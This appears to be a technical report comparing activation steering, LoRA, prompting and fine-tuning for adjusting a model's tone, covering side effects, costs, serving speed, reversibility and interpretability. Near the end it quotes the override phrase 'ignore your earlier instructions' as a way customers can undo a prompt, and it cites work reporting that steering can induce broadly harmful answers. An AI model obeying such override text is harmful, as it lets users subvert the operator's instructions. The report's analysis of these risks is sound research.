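Xu and colleagues compared the costs of steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes, the three methods that they had described with a single formula. For each question, they took one answer that shows the target trait and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers the probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

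Preference measures which of the two answers the model is more likely to give. Utility measures their combined probability, on the assumption that both are proper responses to the question and a working model should give one of them.

Suppose the company's model gives a formal reply a probability of 2% and a chatty reply 6%, so its preference is −1.10 and its utility is −2.44. Steering changes the probabilities to 3% for the formal reply and 1% for the chatty one. Preference has risen to 1.10, but utility has fallen to −3.18 because the model now gives more probability to other text, some of which may be nonsense.

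Xu and colleagues added ten concepts from AxBench to their questions about psychopathic tendencies and power-seeking. They then varied the strength of each finished edit in both directions, in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. All three methods gave similar results. Preference changed almost in proportion to strength at first and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the edit grew stronger in either direction, although a weak edit sometimes raised it.

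LoRA and direct weight changes therefore also have a trade-off between preference and utility. But people normally use a LoRA at its training strength, and a strength of 2 is not equivalent for a LoRA and a vector. The similar curves don't show that the three methods lose equal utility for an equal gain in preference.

The utility measure also counts only two particular answers, so utility falls if steering leads the model to phrase an equally good reply differently. The measure is therefore more convincing for questions with a few possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", than for whole replies.

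To explain the falling utility, Xu and colleagues suggest that ordinary activations lie in a limited region of activation space, and that later layers can't process activations far outside it. They model the decay on each side of zero as

D(α) = [1 + (α − a)² / L]⁻ᵖ

where a, L and p are fitted numbers. Curves based on this formula matched most of the data closely. That is weak evidence for the explanation, because the fit uses separate values of a, L and p for positive and negative strengths and could follow many smooth curves.

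### Changes in other behaviours

Benchmark accuracy doesn't show whether a model steered to be more formal also becomes colder or more long-winded. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured such side effects for 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They computed difference-in-means vectors and added each at a single layer, at every token of the prompt and reply. Around 50 vectors per model reliably changed their target behaviour. For each of these, the researchers generated replies at five steering strengths, and a language-model judge scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

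Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 per vector. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A single pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation. Overlap between the definitions explains some of this, since a vector for conciseness should reduce the depth of explanations. It does not explain most of it, because the main pattern in unsteered replies accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variation. The company should check whether its formality vector also changes the length and detail of replies.

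The side effects between two behaviours can also have opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs.

A common way to check whether two steering vectors will interfere is to compute the cosine between them and assume that nearly perpendicular vectors will not. But the cosine is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict when steering one behaviour increases a second while steering the second decreases the first. Measures based on the cosine explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Raj found a correlation of 0.29 between the cosine and the effect of steering one behaviour on another, but only 0.04 when the signs of both were ignored, so the cosine weakly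 predicts the direction of a side effect and barely predicts its size.

Raj also found the largest side effects about 42% of the way through the network. In three of the four models, the best layers for steering were between 35% and 52% of the way through. The layer where a vector works best may therefore also be where it has the largest side effects.

Ong and colleagues predicted some side effects of steering without steering the model. They used ordinary text to learn how a shift at one layer affects a later layer, then applied probes at the later layer to estimate which behaviours would change. Their method correctly predicted the direction of change for 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged as large.

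*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering vectors derived from a narrow task can make a model give harmful answers on many unrelated subjects.

### Side effects of prompts and fine-tuning

Steering would still be the most specific method if prompts and fine-tuning had worse side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 steering, prompting and fine-tuning methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Earlier benchmarks covered parts of the problem. Besides the target concept, AxBench measures only relevance and fluency, while SteeringSafety, by Siu and colleagues, measures how steering affects nine aspects of safety.

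Yang and colleagues used eleven measures, including general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, and how readily the model complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. They divided each loss by the range of its scale and averaged the results. A low average can hide a serious problem. If relevance falls from 1.8 to 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 2, the loss is 0.2, but the average is only 0.018 if nothing else changes. Gains also offset losses. For example, a model that refuses everything would improve on harmful requests and get worse on harmless ones.

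On both models, any activation steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than the prompting baseline also had a larger average loss. Heyman and Vandeputte's every-layer edit, which beat prompting on AxBench, raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12. Stronger effects generally came with larger side effects, as in Xu and colleagues' curves. Vectors computed by subtraction usually had a worse trade-off than trained edits.

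The table shows part of the evidence for the smaller model. All scores run from 0 to 2, and each method with an adjustable strength used the setting that best balanced concept, relevance and fluency.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Instruction from a fixed template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
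| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Varying strength, every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The difference in means has by far the worst ratio of gain to loss, losing almost as much relevance and fluency as it gains in concept. The prompting result depends heavily on who writes the instruction. With a fixed template, prompting lost as much relevance as LoRA and gained less in concept. Some loss of relevance is unavoidable in this test, because a reply about tax forms becomes less relevant if it has to mention weddings. The losses may be smaller for a trait such as formality, which suits any subject.

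Side effects also depended on the language of the prompt, so a company with customers in several countries can't rely on tests in English alone. When Yang and colleagues gave the 2-billion-parameter model prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the target concept mostly appeared as strongly as in English, but relevance fell further than in English for 11 of the 13 methods they compared. For the difference-in-means method, the drop grew from 0.27 to 0.61.

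Fine-tuning also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task erodes abilities the model already had. Ostermann and colleagues consider full fine-tuning prone to it, and InstructGPT's lower scores on public benchmarks are one example. LoRA might cause less forgetting, since a low-rank change has fewer ways to disturb the model. In the table, LoRA lost less than half as much relevance as supervised fine-tuning and gained nearly as much in concept, which fits this expectation. However, Yang and colleagues tested fine-tuning on 13 concepts here and LoRA on 50. The results are also only indirect evidence about forgetting, because a reply can go off topic without the model having forgotten anything.

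### Steering only when a test is met

If most messages need no steering, the simplest way to reduce side effects is to leave those messages alone. Lee and colleagues developed this approach for refusals in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), because a refusal vector added to every input makes a model refuse harmless requests too. Their method, CAST, uses a behaviour vector v and a condition vector c, which represents the kind of input that should trigger the behaviour. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes the test as a comparison of cosine similarity with a threshold θ:

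if cos(h, c) > θ, then h becomes h + αv

Suppose the company wants extra formality only for complaints, with c = (0, 1, 0) and θ = 0.6. A complaint gives the activation (1, 3, 1), whose cosine with c is 0.90, so the software steers. A question about opening hours gives (3, 1, 1), with a cosine of 0.30, so the software does not steer.

CAST runs the test once, while the model processes the prompt. If the prompt passes, the behaviour vector acts on every token of the reply. The test limits steering to certain conversations but doesn't make the vector's effects more specific within them. If a complaint about a late parcel passed the test, the reply would still be subject to all the vector's side effects.

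The benefit also depends on the accuracy of the test. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages are complaints, and the test catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the other messages. The software then steers 135 conversations, a third of which are not complaints. Lee and colleagues warn that their method is highly sensitive to its settings, and that an imperfect refusal vector may fail to produce refusals even when the condition is met.

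A yes-or-no test also applies either the full edit or none, even in borderline cases. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, report that *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) instead scales the edit with the output of a trained probe. They object that such methods still add the whole vector whenever they act. GAPS chooses which individual numbers of the activation to change at each generation step, so it narrows both location and coverage. Raj cites it as reporting a better balance between target behaviour and capability.

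Other methods can also be applied conditionally. The company could apply a LoRA only to complaints, or write "If the customer is complaining, reply formally" in the prompt. With the prompt, the model itself has to detect complaints.

### Training against side effects

Another approach is to train the model so that steering disturbs it less. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues propose this in *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024). Before anyone uses the steering vector, they train the model to minimise

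E[KL(p(steered) ‖ p(original))]

The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero if they are the same. Here it compares the next-token predictions of the steered model with those of the original, and E is the average over randomly chosen steering vectors. Training applies one vector to each small batch of examples, with a random positive or negative strength, and leaves some batches unsteered to preserve the model's normal abilities. It changes the model through a rank-128 LoRA.

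Taken to its limit, this training would make the model ignore steering vectors altogether, even where the company wants them to work. Stickland and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen in theory. The method makes most sense if training uses only prompts where steering should change nothing, so that the vector can still affect other prompts. The company also has to fine-tune its model before it can steer, which removes one of the attractions of steering.

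Xu and colleagues leave the model alone and train the edit against side effects. For a pair of answers with losses L₊ = −log P₊ and L₋ = −log P₋, they minimise

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

The first two terms keep both answers probable, which protects utility. The last term becomes zero once preference (L₋ − L₊) reaches the target θ, so training stops increasing preference.

On Gemma 2 9B, the new method raised a trained vector's combined AxBench score for concept, relevance and fluency to 1.65, from 1.45 with the standard loss. An existing method that trains on preferences between answers reached 1.56, and it scored slightly higher than the new method when applied to LoRA and direct weight changes. The test had only 80 examples, so it shows a clear gain over the standard loss but can't show which of the other two methods is better.

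### Combining adaptations

When the company adds a second adaptation, side effects matter even more, because each one can disturb the other. Suppose it has a formality vector u and a politeness vector v, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.5 between them. It has tested each one separately and found that a strength of 4 works well. If it adds both at that strength, the push along u is

4 + 4 × 0.5 = 6

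and the push along v is also 6. Each vector contributes half its strength in the other's direction, so the model may become stiffer and more effusive than the company intended. To restore a push of 4 along both, the company has to lower each strength to 4/1.5, or about 2.67.

More generally, if the cosine is c and the company wants pushes of p along u and q along v, it needs strengths of

(p − cq)/(1 − c²) for u, and (q − cp)/(1 − c²) for v

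For a push of 4 towards formality and none towards politeness, the strengths are 5.33 and −2.67. If the two vectors are almost parallel, 1 − c² is close to zero, so the strengths become very large and cause damage.

This correction controls only the geometry at the edited layer. Ong and colleagues' results show that behaviour can follow a different pattern, so the company would do better to measure the effects directly. Suppose one unit of the formality vector raises formality by 0.5 points and politeness by 0.2, while one unit of the politeness vector raises politeness by 0.5 and lowers formality by 0.1. To raise both traits by one point, it needs strengths a and b that satisfy

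0.5a − 0.1b = 1 and 0.2a + 0.5b = 1

The solution is about 2.22 for formality and 1.11 for politeness. A single cosine could not produce these unequal values from two vectors of the same length with equal targets. The calculation still assumes that the effects add up, which is often false in a non-linear network. For example, if a unit outputs max(0, z − 1), z starts at 0 and each vector adds 0.6 to z, neither vector changes the output alone, but together they raise it to 0.2.

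The company can also add two LoRAs by using W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. It has to add the products, since adding the matrices first gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

and the last two terms belong to neither LoRA. Even the correct sum is harder to control than two vectors. Each LoRA's push depends on the activation, so the overlap changes from token to token and no fixed reduction in strength removes it. Ostermann and colleagues write that combining LoRAs cleanly remains challenging.

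Task arithmetic applies the same idea to all the weights. If Φ is the original set of weights and two fine-tuned versions have weights Φ₁ and Φ₂, the combined model has the weights

Φ + λ₁(Φ₁ − Φ) + λ₂(Φ₂ − Φ)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each change to include. A negative value subtracts a change, much as a negative strength reverses a steering vector. Because the two changes may alter the same weights in conflicting ways, the company would again have to test the combination, and Ostermann and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure directly how well adaptations combine.

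Instructions are the easiest to combine, since the company can write "Reply formally and politely, but keep it short". The model can use the meaning of the words to balance the requests, for example by treating "formally" and "politely" as overlapping. But the company can't calculate in advance how much weight the model will give each request.

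## What each method costs and how easily it is undone

A steering vector is a very small file, so people often call steering inexpensive. *On representation steering* (Zhengxuan Wu, 2025) argues that they rarely calculate the savings, and that a written instruction also takes very few resources. A company choosing a method also has to count the examples it collects, the computing time it spends on training and tuning, and any slowdown in later replies. It needs a model that allows the change, and it may later want to restore the original model.

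### Storage for an 8-billion-parameter model

Suppose the company uses Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8.03 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, one steering vector takes 8 KB and a full copy of the model takes 16 GB.

A rank-8 LoRA adds 8(p + q) numbers to a matrix with p rows and q columns. Each layer of this model has seven weight matrices. Two in attention have 4,096 rows and columns, two more have 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, and the three in the MLP connect 4,096 numbers with 14,336. A LoRA on all of them therefore has

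8 × (2 × 8,192 + 2 × 5,120 + 3 × 18,432) = 655,360

numbers per layer, or about 21 million in total, which take 42 MB. This agrees with the 0.26% of parameters that *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* gives for LoRA on this model.

A 200-token instruction is about 1 KB of text, but it takes up 26 MB of memory while Llama 3.1 8B runs. The model stores the key and value vectors of every token it has processed in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In each of its 32 layers, it stores 1,024 numbers for a token's keys and 1,024 for its values, which makes 65,536 numbers per token. At two bytes each, these take up 131 KB.

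| What the company keeps | Numbers | Size | Size of 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One steering vector | 4,096 | 8 KB | 8 MB |
| One vector per layer | 131,072 | 262 KB | 262 MB |
| Rank-8 activation edit after every layer | 2.1 million | 4.2 MB | 4.2 GB |
| KV cache of a 200-token instruction | 13.1 million | 26 MB | 26 GB |
| Rank-8 LoRA on every matrix | 21 million | 42 MB | 42 GB |
| Full copy | 8.03 billion | 16 GB | 16 TB |

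Cui and Chen put the advantage of steering over trained weights at 5,000 times or more, and the first and fifth rows give about the same ratio. But this compares the smallest kind of steering with a fairly large LoRA. The activation edits that came close to full fine-tuning take 4.2 MB, while a rank-8 LoRA on only the query and value matrices takes 6.8 MB. For a single tone of voice, the company would hardly notice any of these sizes except the full copy. The other sizes start to matter if it keeps a separate version for each of 1,000 clients.

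### Data and training

An instruction needs no training data, though the company should test it on some messages. Cui and Chen tried difference in means with 12 to 2,400 training questions. Accuracy generally rose with more data, but only moderately, and they suggest about 2,000 questions are usually enough. LoRA and trained steering edits need examples of good replies, but neither has a fixed minimum, so the much larger datasets researchers often use for fine-tuning don't show that LoRA needs more data than a trained vector.

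Training fewer parameters does not reduce computation proportionally. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token, and training adds about four more, half to carry the error back through the layers and half to calculate how to change each weight. LoRA avoids most of the weight-change calculations but still has to carry the error back. Training a vector added after layer 15 requires carrying the error back only to that layer. Computing a vector as a difference in means doesn't require carrying an error back, and the model can stop at the chosen layer.

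| Method | Operations per token, per model parameter | Memory for the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6 | 64 GB |
| Rank-8 LoRA | 4 | 168 MB |
| Trained vector after layer 15 | 3 | 33 KB |
| Difference in means at layer 15 | 1 | None |

A trained vector has about 1/5,000 as many numbers as the LoRA, but training it still takes three quarters as much computation per token as training the LoRA. LoRA's main advantage over full fine-tuning is that it needs less memory. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for each number it trains, typically at 32 bits. In full fine-tuning of this model, these averages, the weights and their gradients take up about 96 GB before counting activations, which is more than an 80 GB GPU can hold. LoRA needs little more than the 16 GB for the model itself, plus activations.

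Cui and Chen report that their method takes 103 seconds on average for a dataset of 4,000 questions, compared with hours or days for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a slow baseline because the model has to write many replies during training. One LoRA pass over 2,400 examples of 200 tokens takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations by the rule above, which a GPU that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in under a minute. For a small dataset, training time gives the company little reason to prefer a vector to a LoRA.

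### Tuning, autoencoders and new models

Searching for a layer and a strength can take more work than making the vector. Cui and Chen searched 18 layers and about 14 strengths, or about 250 combinations. Testing every combination on 800 validation questions would require about 200,000 answers. The 103 seconds probably leave out much of this work, since finishing it in that time would require about 2,000 answers per second. The company can skip most of the search by starting from the recommended middle layer and a strength of 1, but it still has to read the replies.

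Other methods need tuning too. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* reports results for each configuration at the best of five learning rates, and the company may try many wordings before settling on an instruction. The company can test another steering strength just by generating new replies, but it has to train again to test another learning rate.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) require the most hidden work. An SAE that expands activations of 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features has about 134 million weights for a single layer, over six times as many as the LoRA. Somebody has to train it on activations from a large amount of text and label its features, but only once, and later users can all reuse it for any of its features. If a suitable SAE is already public, the company only has to find the right feature. Otherwise, training one just to make replies more formal would make little sense.

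Once the company has chosen a feature, it needs only the feature's direction, an 8 KB vector. Some software still runs the whole SAE while the model generates text. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) measured the delay in diffusion language models, which write a text by refining all of it over many steps. Running the SAE increased generation time by 5% to 51%, while adding a vector increased it by at most 3%. The increase was largest in a model that used only 64 steps, because each step was fast and the SAE took up a larger share of it. The percentages may differ in ordinary language models, which write one token at a time.

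When the company changes its model, it usually has to repeat all this work except writing the instruction, because a steering vector, LoRA or SAE is fitted to one set of weights. It can paste the existing instruction into the new model and test whether it still works.

### The running cost of an instruction

The model has to process the instruction before it can reply. For 200 tokens, this takes about 3.2 trillion operations, or roughly a hundredth of a second on the same GPU. After that, every new token attends to the instruction's keys and values. This takes

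2 × 200 × 4,096 × 32 ≈ 52 million

multiplications per token, compared with about 8 billion for the model's weights, so it adds about 0.65%.

The company can avoid repeating even the first step. Serving engines, the programs that run models for many users at once, keep the KV cache of earlier requests. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes how an engine reuses the cache for the longest run of opening tokens that a new request shares with an earlier one, and computes only the rest. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), the SGLang engine arranges the caches in a tree of shared beginnings and discards the least recently used ones. *Vesta* (2026) reports that in a real workload, 80.6% of requests could reuse at least 90% of their prompt's cache, while 8.3% reused less than 5%. To benefit, the company has to put the instruction before the customer's message and word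 it identically in every request.

Wu makes a similar case for prompting. As conversations get longer, an instruction of 50 to 400 tokens makes up a tiny part of the total, while steering still requires extra files and changes to the software. His exact figures are less reliable. He counts keys and values of 64 numbers each per layer, which is the size for a single attention head, and he assumes the LoRA covers only one layer. On his count, a rank-8 LoRA takes 0.39% as much memory as the cache of a 4,096-token conversation. The figure is 7.8% for a LoRA on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B. He also puts the extra computation for a 50-token prompt in a 16,384-token context at 0.0001% in his text but 0.008% in his table.

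His conclusion still holds for a short instruction, but long prompts and busy servers are exceptions. If the company puts 3,000 tokens of examples in the prompt, the cache grows to 393 MB and the extra arithmetic to about 10%. A busy server spends much of its time reading from memory, and for a batch of 64 customers it may read the instruction's 26 MB cache separately for each one. That adds 1.7 GB to the 16 GB of weights it reads for every new token. Some software avoids most of this by reading a shared beginning only once.

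### Why steering can slow a server down

Steering often slows a model measurably because of how the software adds the vector. The 4,096 additions per token should make no measurable difference on their own, since the model already performs billions of other operations. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) built steering into vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, and measured the speed of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The tests used vectors of zeros, so the model wrote the same text with and without steering and any slowdown came from the software. The table shows how many fewer tokens per second the model produced than in plain vLLM. Short replies had up to 128 tokens and long ones up to 2,048.

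| Steering | One request, short | One request, long | Batch, short | Batch, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector at one layer | 10.6% | 13.6% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| One vector at each of 28 layers | 21.3% | 16.2% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors at every layer | 34.4% | 23.0% | 18.9% | 9.4% |

The paper calls this overhead minimal, which is fair for large batches of long replies but not for a single short one. The losses would probably be smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, because each layer takes longer to compute, so the fixed time added by intervening would be a smaller share of the total.

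Steering is much slower outside the serving engine. Much research code steers models through Hugging Face Transformers, a library that gives easy access to activations but generates text slowly. In *vLLM.hook*, Ko and Chen (2026) report that a demonstration with Phi-3-mini took 2.672 seconds in vLLM without steering, 2.712 seconds in vLLM with steering, and 25.122 seconds in Hugging Face with steering. Steering added 1.5% to the time in vLLM, so most of the ninefold difference comes from the choice of software. That choice also explains most of the speedup that Xu, Mei and colleagues claim for their system, which is 10.8 to 22.3 times faster than earlier steering tools that ran on Transformers.

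Part of the slowdown within an engine can come from how the GPU receives its work. Generating a token takes many very short operations, and if the processor starts them one by one, the GPU spends much of its time waiting. Engines therefore record the whole sequence once, as a CUDA graph, and start it with a single command. *Foundry* (2026) shows that generation is noticeably slower without these graphs. The usual way to steer is to attach a small function, called a hook, to a layer, but ordinary hooks run only when the engine doesn't use a graph. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by recording the steering operation as part of the graph.

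A server may also need to steer each request differently. vLLM processes tokens from many requests together, and the company may want formal replies for one request and breezy advertising copy for the next. The plug-in *vLLM-lens*, by Alan Cooney, looks up where each request's tokens begin and end in the batch and adds each vector only to the tokens of the request it is meant for, so one copy of the model can serve both uses at the same time. According to its release post, the plug-in runs 8 to 44 times as fast as existing alternatives on one GPU, but a planned version of a competing tool eliminates this difference.

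A LoRA merged into the model adds no delay, but it gives every customer the same tone. Keeping the LoRA separate adds about 0.26% more arithmetic, and whatever time the software needs to apply it, but lets the company use different LoRAs for different requests. Serving two tones takes 32 GB with merged LoRAs, because each tone needs its own full model, compared with 16 GB plus two 42 MB files with separate ones.

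Steering can also interfere with cache reuse. Applying the vector to the prompt changes the prompt's keys and values in later layers, so a steered request can't share them with an unsteered one, even if the text is the same. LoRA has the same problem. The engine has to record which vector or LoRA each cache belongs to, or it will use the wrong cache for some customers. Contrastive Activation Addition steers only after the prompt, so it leaves the cache of the instruction and the customer's first message unchanged.

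### Access to the model

Steering requires software that can change the model's activations, which the company can run if it has the weights. Most commercial providers of closed models offer only an interface that takes text and returns text. The company can prompt such a model, and some providers will fine-tune it for a fee, but the company can't add its own steering vector unless the provider supports this.

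Even with an open model, access to activations used to require slow research software or changes to the inference engine. Ordinary vLLM supports LoRA but doesn't let users change activations. Ko and Chen surveyed more than 600 conference papers from 2023 to June 2026 and rated an existing way of accessing internal states in vLLM at 12.23% for "programmability", compared with 100% for their own plug-in. They designed both the rating and the plug-in, so the gap is more informative than the perfect score. By 2026, several plug-ins supported steering in vLLM, including with large open models spread across many GPUs. Researchers without that hardware can use the service described in *NNsight and NDIF*, which runs their experiments on the internals of open models on shared GPUs. The main barrier is therefore closed weights rather than model size.

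Ko and colleagues argue that providers need a way to correct a model while it is running, because taking it down for retraining would disrupt everyone who depends on it. A provider can avoid most of this disruption by loading a LoRA, or by training a second copy and switching to it. Steering is still quicker to change, since Ko and colleagues' plug-in can set the vector, strength and layers for each request.

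### What it takes to undo a change

A change is easy to undo if undoing it costs little and the company can undo just the part it wants, such as the change for one customer or half of the effect. Ostermann and colleagues include reversibility in their ratings of the methods, but how easily a company can undo a change also depends heavily on what it has kept.

| Change | How to undo it | What the company must have kept | Smallest part it can usually undo |
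|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Delete the text | Nothing | One request |
| Steering vector | Stop adding it | Nothing | One token |
| Separate LoRA | Unload it | Nothing | One request |
| Merged LoRA | Subtract BA or reload the old weights | B and A, or the old weights | The whole model |
| Full fine-tuning | Reload the old weights | The old weights | The whole model |

The company can weaken a steering vector, or a LoRA kept separate from the model's weights, by lowering its strength. It can weaken full fine-tuning by interpolating between the original and fine-tuned weights, if it has both. A prompt instruction has no numerical strength to adjust.

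Subtracting a merged LoRA may not restore the exact original weights, because the computer rounds each weight. Suppose a weight is 1 and the LoRA adds 0.003. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the nearest available number to 1.003 is 1, so the merged weight is still 1. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.996 rather than the original 1. Reloading the original weights from a saved file avoids this error.

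Steering can be switched off quickly, which limits the harm from its side effects. Cui and Chen, whose sycophancy vectors lowered accuracy on general knowledge questions by 21 points on average, recommend turning steering off whenever the model isn't doing the task the vector was meant for. A company could do this for each request, and the only extra work would be deciding which requests need the vector.

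But the company may not want everyone to be able to undo a change. A customer who types "ignore your earlier instructions" may get a chatty reply, and Wu notes that such attacks can override a written instruction. A customer has no equally direct way to turn off a vector, although some messages may weaken its effect.

### Whether fine-tuning is irreversible

The company can undo fine-tuning exactly by keeping the original 16 GB weights file and restarting the server with it. People sometimes call fine-tuning irreversible because it overwrites the weights, and without the saved file nobody could work out the old weights, since many different starting points could have led to the new ones. Loading the file and recording new CUDA graphs takes time, but a second server can do this while the first keeps serving customers.

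A company that fine-tunes a model in stages can't easily undo just one of them. Suppose it trains the model on formal replies in January and on new product information in February, then decides in March that the replies are too stiff. Reloading the original weights would also remove the product information. The company could subtract January's change from the current weights, as in task arithmetic, but February's training started from the January model and may depend on that change. The only reliable way to remove just the formal style is to repeat February's training from the original weights.

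Separate modules make this easier, though they can depend on one another too. If the company adds a formality vector in January and trains a LoRA in February while the vector is on, the LoRA may learn to correct for the vector. It would then still apply that correction after the company removes the vector in March. Cui and Chen's vectors can also depend on a prompt. In one experiment, they put ten examples in the prompt and computed the vector from the mistakes the model still made. If the examples were later removed, the vector would be made for a different set of mistakes.

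A company can't undo fine-tuning if it has lost the original weights or never had them. If a provider fine-tunes a closed model for the company and later withdraws the original, the company can't restore it. If the company has published its fine-tuned model, it can't take back the copies others have downloaded.

### What remains after steering stops

Switching a vector off stops new edits but leaves the results of earlier ones. If the company turns off formality halfway through a conversation, the model's earlier replies remain in the text and act as examples of formal writing. The next reply may therefore stay formal, just as it would if a person had written the earlier ones. To remove this influence, the company has to delete or rewrite those replies.

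The KV cache can also preserve the effect of steering after the steering vector is turned off. If the company steered after layer 15, the steered tokens have altered keys and values in layers 16 to 32. Suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to those tokens, and steering shifted each of their value vectors by (1, 0, 0). The head's output is still shifted by (0.7, 0, 0) after steering stops. The company can discard the cache and process the conversation again, which takes about a sixth of a second for 3,000 tokens on the GPU assumed earlier. Steering then affects later output only through the words already in the conversation.

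Steering can also be undone by accident when an engine discards its cache without the user's knowledge. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that, with its steering hooks in vLLM, recomputing the cache removes the steering from earlier tokens, even though the experimenter never turned it off. This is a particular risk in long texts, and the paper's experiments allowed up to 24,576 tokens.

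*Knowledge Packs* (2026) deliberately steers the model through its cache. It takes the difference between the cached values of 30 good and bad examples and adds it to a fresh cache. It leaves the keys unchanged because models rotate keys according to their position, and adding keys from different positions gives useless results. Changing the middle third of the layers worked as well as changing all of them. The steering exists only in the cache, so the company would undo it by deleting the cache rather than switching off a running edit.

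Steering can also end up in the weights. If the company trains its next model on steered replies, that model may learn the formal tone and keep it without any vector. The company could also add the vector to a bias, which has exactly the same effect as adding it at every token. Llama 3.1 8B has no bias at the end of its MLPs, so the company would have to create one, which makes the 16 GB file 8 KB larger. It can undo this by setting the bias to zero, as long as it knows that the bias came from the vector. In a model that already had a bias there, the vector would be added to the existing values. A company that had kept neither the vector nor the old weights could not then recover the original, just as it couldn't after fine-tuning without a copy of the old weights.

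## Whether steering makes the change easier to interpret

A company that keeps its formality vector can see exactly what it added to the model. Ostermann and colleagues count this as an advantage of steering because the edit is explicit, its direction may correspond to a concept people understand, and the company can trace it to a particular layer or component.

Calling a change "interpretable" can mean that a person can see what changed, say what the change means, or explain why it produced the behaviour. A person can easily do one of these without being able to do another. The company can print all 4,096 numbers of a vector without knowing what they stand for, and it can call the vector "formality" without knowing how the later layers turn it into words.

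### Seeing, naming and explaining

The table applies the first two senses to the 8-billion-parameter model from the cost comparison.

| Adaptation | What a person can see | What suggests its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A line of text | The words themselves |
| Full fine-tuning | About 8 billion changed weights | The training data |
| Rank-8 LoRA on every matrix | 21 million numbers | The training data |
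| Difference in means | 4,096 numbers | The contrast between two sets of examples |
| Trained vector | 4,096 numbers | The training data |
| SAE feature | One feature and its new value | The feature's label |

The instruction does best in both columns because anyone can read "Reply in formal English". A steering vector is far smaller than a weight update, but its numbers are no easier to read. Interpreting it requires other evidence, and for a trained vector that evidence comes from the same source as for a LoRA.

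No method in the table comes with an explanation of why the behaviour changed. An edit at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B does not show how the next 17 layers turn the shift into a polite sentence. Likewise, the wording of an instruction shows what the company asked for but not how the model carries it out. Ostermann and colleagues warn that steering can give a "misleading sense of understanding", because changing a behaviour does not show that anyone has captured the reasoning behind it.

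Steering can also be harder to detect afterwards than fine-tuning. Comparing a model's weights file with the original will show whether someone has fine-tuned it. A steering vector leaves the file unchanged, so an auditor investigating a strange reply a customer got last month needs a log of which vectors were in use. Ostermann and colleagues note that this complicates accountability.

### When success does not give a vector a meaning

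A difference-in-means vector at least starts from a contrast that someone chose. However, its name describes only that contrast, and the vector may also capture other differences between the examples. If the company's formal replies are also longer, the "formality" vector partly represents length.

A trained vector has no such starting point. Training keeps whatever lowers the loss, which need not be a concept. Hsu and colleagues showed this when they succeeded with random directions. But the constant vectors that Wang and colleagues found inside some LoRAs did point towards general concepts. So a trained vector may have a meaning, but its performance is not evidence of one. The company would have to test for meaning separately, for instance by adding the vector while the model writes about unrelated subjects.

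### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make a more general objection in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They argue that a steering vector is not identifiable, meaning that observations of the model's behaviour cannot determine a unique vector, because many vectors produce the same behaviour.

Their proof is short. For a small push, adding αv to an activation changes the model's output scores by approximately

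αJv

where J is a matrix that gives the sensitivity of every score to every number in the activation. Suppose that some other vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. If the later layers ignored the third number in the three-number example, the vectors (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 5) would be equivalent, although they point in very different directions.

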